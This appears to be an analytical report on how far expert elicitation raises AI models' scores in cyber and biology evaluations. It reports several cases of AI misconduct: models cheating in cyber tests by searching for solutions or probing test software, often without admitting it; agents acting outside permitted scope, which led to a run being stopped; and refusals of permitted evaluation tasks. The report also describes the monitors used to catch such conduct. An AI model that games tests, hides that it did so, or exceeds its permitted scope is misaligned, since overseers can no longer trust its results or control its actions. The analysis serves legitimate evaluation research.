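HealthBench is the clear exception to the pattern. All six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, although they had up to 10 million. In this test, a model replies to a medical conversation without tools, and a second model grades the reply against criteria that physicians wrote. According to AISI, extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

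This is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. In half of the HealthBench runs, the model received its score after each reply as feedback, yet the larger budget still raised performance by only 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 without feedback. Almost every run ended because the model had started repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the small gains: the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grading model may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the harness may have been a poor fit for the task.

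The models could also still produce better answers. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best, the share of conversations with a reply above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. This gain depends on someone knowing which reply is best.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam are better evidence that feedback matters. Repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. This feedback is artificial for academic questions, because a person with a real question has no answer key. It is much more realistic for capture-the-flag tasks, because attackers usually notice when an attack has worked. The study had no cyber runs without feedback, so it can't show how much of the improvement on those tasks depended on feedback.

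### How much of the expert's advantage is budget

If a specialist team gives a model 50 million tokens and an automated pipeline gives it 2.5 million, the specialists will appear to have elicited far more capability, even if they used the same harness and never read a transcript. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a language model for security work, states that a score on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, "measures the budget as much as the model" when the budget isn't given.

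In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 percentage points for each doubling of the token budget. At that rate, eight times the budget would add 16 points, as much as the gap between the expert and automated tests in the worked example at the start.

Some engineering is still necessary to make a large budget useful. Both AISI and Irregular needed a way to condense the agent's history, and AISI says it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. But AISI used the same standard summary tool for all its models, which is far less work than weeks of tuning by specialists.

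In 2024, by contrast, skill mattered much more than budget. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of tasks from a competition for secondary-school students. Their best agent solved 81 of 85 usable tasks (95%), while earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72% with various models and harnesses. Palisade used newer models than some of those teams, so the fairest comparison is within its own experiments.

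GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in a plain harness with one attempt per task, and 43 with ten. In Palisade's redesigned harness, it solved 79 with only five attempts. If the plain harness with ten attempts represents a fixed pipeline, the gap was 36 tasks, or 42 percentage points. The redesigned agent could take 30 turns per attempt instead of 10, but this explains little of the difference. A version of the new harness limited to 10 turns per attempt, with a stronger model doing the planning, still solved 77 tasks with half as many total turns as the plain harness had over ten attempts.

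Most of the redesign fixed fairly ordinary problems with the plain harness. Agents had found flags but run out of turns before submitting them, and they could see only the last five steps and the first 500 characters of each result. Palisade gave them the full history, longer results and the tools they had been trying to use, and had the model write out its reasoning before each command. Palisade also made the model produce commands and flags in a fixed format. Without this change, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, a larger drop than from removing the extra tools or the planning step.

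METR would call many of these spurious failures. Palisade also spent several weeks improving its agent on the same tasks it reported results for, so the 42 points may overstate how well the harness would do on other tasks. A similar experiment today would probably find a smaller gap, because tuning agents can now fix many such failures without help.

### Outside teams and open competitions

Palisade next asked other people to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in March 2025 in which AI agents attempted the same challenges as human teams. The agents worked without human help during the events, but people had built and prompted the harnesses. The competitions therefore compare several human elicitation efforts, and only the least customised entries resemble automated elicitation.

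The first event, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that could all be done on the agent's own machine. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its older harness, React&Plan, would solve about half. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had a more varied set of 62 challenges, and about two-thirds required the agent to interact with an outside machine.

| Agent | Preparation | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 | Rank of 403 teams | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 | Rank of 8,129 teams |
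|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Custom harness, about 500 developer hours | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Ordinary product with a prompt for these tasks | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| Imperturbable | Existing tools, 17 developer hours | 19 | 33 | did not enter | – |
| React&Plan, run by Palisade | Harness from the 2024 study | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |

The best agent ranked in the top 5% of registered teams at the first event. This ranking somewhat overstates its performance because most registered teams solved nothing. Among the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13%. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI ranked in roughly the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour.

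On the easier challenges, a system that took 500 hours to engineer ranked one place above an ordinary coding product with a suitable prompt. If Palisade had relied on React&Plan alone, it would have estimated AI capability at 70% on those tasks when 95% was achievable. But Palisade found the higher figure itself by trying a second harness, so the 25-point difference is weaker evidence for asking outsiders than it appears.

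The results were quite different at the harder event, where CAI solved 15 more challenges than Palisade's Claude Code set-up, a difference of 24 percentage points. Palisade attributes the gap to its harness, which was not designed to interact with outside machines. CAI's extra engineering therefore mattered a lot, though perhaps mainly because it included a connection to outside machines that Palisade's harness lacked.

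Petrov and Volkov recommend such bounties as a cheap way to keep up with AI capabilities. The prizes totaled $7,500. Even if CAI had won all of it, its developers would have earned $15 an hour, so the participants bore much of the real cost. None of the nine start-ups that Palisade invited accepted, although CAI's team came forward on its own.

Another competition, NeuroGrid, run by the training company Hack The Box in November 2025, allowed people to supervise the agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. One human team solved all 36, and the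 best AI team solved 32.

These figures measure something close to uplift, since both people and models contributed. The teams also chose whether to use AI, and strong teams may be more likely to use it. At Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Still, the NeuroGrid results suggest that agents help average participants more than excellent ones, which is a reason not to judge AI by comparing it with the typical competitor.

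### Agents that improve themselves

A Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues tested how far an agent could improve on InterCode-CTF without human help or a stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open model. Its success rate on 36 test tasks started at 0.58, and the best result was more than 40% higher, or at least 0.81. The improvement took no more than eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost less than $36.

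The starting score allowed one attempt per task, whereas the highest scores allowed several, so some of the gain came from extra attempts. No human team worked on the same model. Palisade's specialists reached a higher score on a similar selection of tasks, but they used GPT-4o, so the difference between the two results does not measure the gap between automated and expert elicitation. The Princeton result does show that automated improvement was already cheap in early 2025, even with a model that anyone could download.

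Capture-the-flag tasks have since become cheaper to solve. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on 70 capture-the-flag-style tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

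### Whether saturated tasks hide the gap

By late 2026, most of the tasks in these experiments were no longer difficult for leading models. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says that both open and closed models often scored above 80% on Cybench and two other public cyber tests, NYU CTF and CyberGym. According to *Section 3*, an online restatement of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model had solved on the first attempt all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reports a broader claim by the co-founder of Armadin, a company that tests security with AI agents, who said that his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

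When a plain automated run already scores close to 100% on capture-the-flag tasks, a weak elicitation method and an excellent one get nearly the same score. A small gap between automated and expert elicitation on these tasks is therefore not evidence that the gap is small on tasks that are still hard.

One way to test the objection is to look only at the hardest tasks. AISI has six that take an expert eight hours or more. With a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Specialists could not have improved Mythos Preview's score, and GPT-5.5 needed only a larger token budget. The gap on these tasks is therefore close to zero, but they are saturated too, so the result doesn't answer the objection.

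The older results are more useful here because models then had room to improve. CAI and Palisade's Claude Code tied at 19 out of 20 on the easy set, but CAI scored 24 points higher on the harder one. Better engineering raised GPT-4o's score by 42 points on tasks that are easy for later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes reports that outside groups, using their own scaffolding, found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had shown. The objection is therefore largely right that a gap near zero on saturated tasks is poor evidence of a gap near zero on harder ones.

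Specialists may not still be 24 or 42 points ahead on today's difficult tasks, because much of their advantage in those cases came from fixing output formats, connections and other obvious faults, which a tuning agent can also do. Settling the matter would require giving a tuning agent and a team of specialists the same model, the same budget and new tasks that the model solves perhaps a third of the time, which none of these studies did. Open models would be good candidates, since they are cheap to run and still fail some of AISI's tasks. AISI tested them without special elicitation and thinks their scores are probably slightly too low.

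It is becoming difficult to find tasks that stay hard for long enough. The cyber tests that Anthropic highlights for Claude Mythos 5.1 now include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are about developing working exploits. AISI has been building harder cyber ranges, but GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten the most difficult one by early December 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

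## Cyber: attack simulations and real networks

Most capture-the-flag tasks test a single skill. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to move between many machines, use what they find on one to reach the next, and recover from mistakes made hours earlier. AISI's cyber ranges simulate this longer kind of attack. A single attempt can take most of a day, so a tuning agent gets far fewer trials to learn from. Attacks on real networks are also harder to score, because nobody knows beforehand which flaws the networks contain. A scoring program has no hidden string to look for, so people have to judge what the agent found.

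### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human about 20 hours. This is an estimate rather than a timed result, but it is well above the 12 hours for AISI's longest capture-the-flag task. The agent starts with access to the network, so the simulation does not test how an attacker gets in.

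AISI found that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every attempt would have failed under the 2.5-million-token limit AISI uses for time horizons.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
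| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished twice as often. Each version had ten attempts, and two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which makes a real improvement more likely. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

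Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on a task this long. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*^32. A 30% completion rate requires *p* = 0.963 and a 60% rate requires *p* = 0.984, so about 2 percentage points of extra reliability per step double the completion rate. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them. But it suggests that a repair to the harness that barely changes a model's capture-the-flag score could still greatly improve its results on a range.

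Results for open models also show that performance on short tasks poorly predicts performance on long ones. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on capture-the-flag tasks but fell below the older Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, while another open model, GLM-5.2, was about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek may have dropped because it is a weaker model or because the harness suited it badly over long runs.

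A larger token budget will not always close such a gap. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, Sonnet 4.5 stalled at a low level, probably because it lacked the skill. The newer Mythos Preview completed a high number of steps but levelled off before finishing them all. Specialists might have got it through the remaining steps, but the study did not test this.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences and a planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents were told only to take control of the simulated company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, designed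 experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it earlier had the best result in AISI's comparison on The Last Ones.

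These results have important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. AISI also disabled one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The network was small and had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

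Specialists could raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate by at most about 22 points, since with only 12 runs its true rate could be as low as about 78%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain from specialists could be anywhere from zero to 100 points. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

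Using agents to tune the harness on a range like this would be slow and expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Detecting a 5-point improvement would require about 1,540 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's medians, those would cost about $260,000 and take around 20 days with 50 runs at once.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

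In penetration testing, security professionals attack a network with its owner's permission to find flaws before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work at least ten hours.

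The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor model gives jobs to other agents, keeps notes and a task list, and summarises progress so work can continue in a fresh session. A separate component checks findings before the system submits them. The researchers ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours in each of two configurations and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

Scoring took expert work because the researchers had to check every reported flaw with the university's IT staff. Each valid finding earned points for its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw but didn't show what an attacker could do with it lost a few points and earned none for exploitation.

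| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Rank among 15 with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come third by number of valid findings and second by severity alone. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. They also report a cost of $18 an hour, but that is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh.

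The three GPT-5 rows come closest to measuring the gap, because the model, network and scoring rule were the same. If the fixed pipeline is represented by Codex, specialist engineering added 15 points; if it is represented by CyAgent, a simpler research harness, it added 34. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the short tasks in Cybench and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. This fits the argument that a harness matters more as tasks get longer.

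Part of the advantage on the real network came from continuing to work. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS did not when using the same underlying model. A tuning agent might now fix such failures, and the runs on Zero Energy show that newer models can keep working for much longer than ten hours. The 34-point difference is therefore probably too high for current models.

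The study also ran each configuration only once and had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test. Ten hours is short for work that normally takes one to two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and let through some actions they would otherwise have blocked.

### What the agents missed

ARTEMIS reported many more nonexistent flaws than the professionals did. Across its two configurations, 7 of its 22 findings were invalid, compared with about 2 of their 71. In one case it reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

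ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system they operated through a visual display, while ARTEMIS submitted only minor problems with the same system and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep investigating after an initial discovery. But working through text helped ARTEMIS on an older server whose web page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up on that server, and both versions of ARTEMIS found its flaw.

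Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints to test whether it could find four flaws it had missed. The hints had five levels of detail, and each trial lasted up to two hours. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once and succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials. It succeeded in at most one of the eight trials that used the two least detailed levels of hints. The researchers conclude that the agent had more trouble noticing promising signs than acting on them.

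This small experiment in expert steering shows that a person can draw out abilities that an agent doesn't display in an unguided run. But the people writing the hints already knew the answers, so the result overstates what specialists could do on an unfamiliar network. In a fairer test, a professional who didn't know where the flaws were would guide the agent.

### Reading the transcripts

Specialists can also correct a score after the run ends. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Staff first read some of the failed attempts and noticed that some models refused to take part, while others gave up after a while and asked the user for help. They then used programs and another language model to look for these patterns on a larger scale.

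One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It used the answer-submission tool about 60,000 times across 710 attempts, mostly to enter a refusal. A scoring program would record the refused attempts as failures of ability. For example, if a model solves 40% of the tasks it tries but refuses 30% of all tasks at random, its reported score is 28%.

Cheating creates the opposite error. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model tested for cheating attempted it in some of its cyber runs. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions or probed the test software for the answer. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than 50% of the time, and many had not mentioned cheating in their written reasoning.

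AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor, a language model that reads the full record of each run. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts from all its published capability evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

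If only the specialists' runs receive this review, undetected cheating inflates the automated score and unnoticed refusals lower it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Stopping a run

Some problems must be dealt with during the run. In Lin's study, a researcher watched each agent throughout and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. No agent left the permitted area. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped a cyber evaluation in July 2026 after agents acted outside its permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

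Constant human supervision becomes impractical as runs get longer. Watching GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs on Zero Energy would take one observer about 470 hours, assuming each run lasted the median length. Automated monitors can do much of the watching, but people still have to set limits, investigate alarms and decide whether an unusual action is a legitimate part of the test.

### Where agents match professionals

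Agents can now find new flaws in real software without expert guidance. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes tests in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a target, its source code and standard research tools. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser. The elicitation was automated, because OpenAI allowed human experts to supervise safety and check the findings but not to suggest ideas or direct the work.

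Performance on real targets is still uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human difficulty ratings are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model.

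The best agents therefore work at about expert level when they search a network systematically, follow many leads at once, or complete a long attack on a small simulated network that nobody is defending. They are less dependable at deciding whether a finding is real and at staying within the rules, so professionals still have to check the results. The models that had trouble with graphical interfaces and a high rate of false findings were released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-6 Astra still fails on the hardest real targets in Irregular's tests. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy included defenders who notice an attack and respond to it, so it is unknown how well agents would cope with them.

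## Biology: problems solved at a computer

Many biology questions have answers that a program can check within seconds, such as a multiple-choice answer or a DNA sequence. Only specialists can judge whether a long written plan would work. Models now do very well on most of the tasks that a program can check, but their written plans still contain serious mistakes. The user's own expertise seems to matter more for these plans.

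The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a widely used test that is quick to mark. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks which of several statements about it are true. An answer earns the mark only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists score about 22%. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already matched the median virologist in that person's own narrow field. Cai, who works at SecureBio, notes that the test is limited in an important way because the model answers each question once and nobody asks a follow-up.

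### Novices with models against models alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, allowed much longer conversations. It compared biology novices who could use several models with novices who had only the ordinary internet.

The study had two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each, with or without models. The eight task sets had time limits from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design problem in several parts. Participants with model access could consult models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5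 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a correct answer:

odds = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the starting accuracy. From the same 5% start, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27%.

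| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% on average, 21.1% at best |
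| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | below novices with models, on average |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, all but molecular biology. But the experts could not use a model and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The result shows that novices with a model can outscore specialists who have less time and no model, which is still a large change from what novices could do before.

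The results for models working alone matter more for elicitation. They scored 24 points higher on molecular biology and 18 points higher on LAB-Bench than novices who had models to help them. A novice could have pasted in each question and copied the answer, so many must have asked worse questions or rejected good answers.

Under strict marking, a question earns credit only if every statement in it is judged correctly, so even a small error rate per statement lowers the score substantially. If a question has six statements and the chance of judging each one correctly is independent of the others, a score of 49% requires about 89% accuracy per statement, and a score of 25% requires about 80%.

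The participants' notes suggest how this happened. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe. One person working on a virology question found that Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers, and researched the point independently. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall, since 89.6% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

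The choice of model may explain part of the difference. The 49.2% and 60.5% appear to be scores for the best standalone model on each set, whereas the novices used whichever models they liked. Only a third of their messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular model. The study gives an average for the standalone models on the human pathogen questions, and novices with models matched it.

Humanity's Last Exam provides only thin evidence that people improved on the models, or that, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, conversation helps with more open-ended questions. The study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so a score of 27.8% is equivalent to five correct answers, and the best standalone model was only about one question behind. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

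The long virology problem provides no better evidence. The researchers gave the human participants the key scientific paper, while the standalone models had to find suitable literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. The human version of the prompt also left out an instruction worth three of the ten marks in one part, so the researchers graded people on the other seven.

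The study shows that human steering can lower a score, but it does not show that expert steering would, because the people using models were novices and the experts worked without them. The standalone models answered most sets from a simple prompt, with no examples or tuning, so a better automated method might have scored higher still. The study therefore does not measure the gap between automated and expert elicitation.

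### Agents on biology tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) covers some of what the VCT leaves out. It gave eight models a command line and biology software and ran each model ten times on three kinds of task. The first is to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence. The second is a sensitive design problem about the screening of DNA orders, for which no published method exists. The third is to write code for a laboratory robot that handles small amounts of liquid. A program marks all three and gives partial credit.

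| Participant | DNA fragment design | Sensitive design problem | Laboratory robot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | refused over 90% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
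| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |

\* The model refused at least half of the attempts.

Every model that answered beat the median expert, though Claude Sonnet 4 did so only narrowly on the sensitive problem. Models did best on problems with well-documented methods and worst on those where they had to invent a method. The scores exclude refusals. If refusals counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design would fall to 50% or less.

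The human scores come from 175 hours of work by biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task. Liu and colleagues think these experts could have done better. Biologists would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, but the test required code, and several people lost marks through programming errors. The experts also got no feedback between tasks. So they were probably under-elicited too, and the models' lead over them is partly due to the test's format.

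In one part of the work, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a real laboratory robot while a human assistant told it where the materials were and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, a better success rate than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model, when working alone, did not always check its script in the simulator. The assistant's help required no knowledge of biology, and a harness could do the same by rejecting any script that does not run, so testers could easily automate this elicitation gain.

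Analysing biological data also suits automatic marking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a set of 99 problems on which a program scores only the final answer. At least one of up to five experts solved 76 of them, and Claude Mythos Preview got 82.6% of those right, so better elicitation could add at most about 17 points on these problems. No expert solved the other 23, and Anthropic does not know whether all of them have a solution. They may leave more room for a gap between automated and expert elicitation, but a low score on a problem that might be impossible is weak evidence about elicitation.

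Models do not lead on every automated test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts. That model is no longer among OpenAI's strongest.

### Biologists who use the model

Developers also run trials in which people write a complete plan with a model's help. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early one by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of what a good plan must contain.

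A later trial comes closest in biology to measuring the gap directly. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on that model's abilities and risks. PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical checks, and failing any one of these would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself in an agentic harness with extra tools, to see whether this would make up for poor elicitation by the human participants.

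| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview reportedly earned 64% of the available points on average, against 37% for six biologists who had only the internet. The difference is about 26 points on the 96-point rubric, and Anthropic calls it significant.

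On average, the biologists working with the model did no better than the model alone. They passed 76% of the critical checks and the standalone model passed 78%, a gap of about −2 points. This difference is far too small to be meaningful with groups of this size. It also measures the gap only approximately, because the participants knew biology but were not necessarily good at getting the best from a model, and the agents had more tools.

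The best protocol from a biologist had two critical failures, and the best from an agent had three. This is weak evidence that the most skilful users can draw out something that agents miss, because there were 12 biologists and only five agent runs. If the two groups were equally good, the best protocol would still come from a biologist 71% of the time (12 in 17).

Comparisons between models in this trial are also unreliable. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made one more critical error on average than those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group may have benefited from being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The difference may also be due to chance.

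No protocol met Anthropic's standard for notable performance, which was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work to do.

### What specialists add

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more when the task is open-ended. In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours each developing a catastrophic scenario. The external graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model had elaborated on participants' unworkable proposals without questioning them. According to Anthropic, specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity could consistently build largely feasible scenarios with the same model.

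This contrast fits the idea that specialists elicit more capability, but Anthropic had no comparison group of specialists working unaided, so the specialists' own knowledge could also explain it. The specialists also rated the feasibility of the scenarios they had worked on, whereas outside graders judged the other biologists' plans.

The design of OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 comes closer to separating steering from knowledge. The trial compared people with and without the model in two groups, about 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the result only weakly suggests that experts get more out of a model.

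The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, adds an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with people who specialise in using language models. This is closer to expert elicitation than anything in the earlier trials. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Independent graders gave the plant disease teams slightly higher marks but could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The best microbiologist team outscored one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

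Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. Specialists kept a small advantage because they could spot technical problems. They noticed, for example, a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

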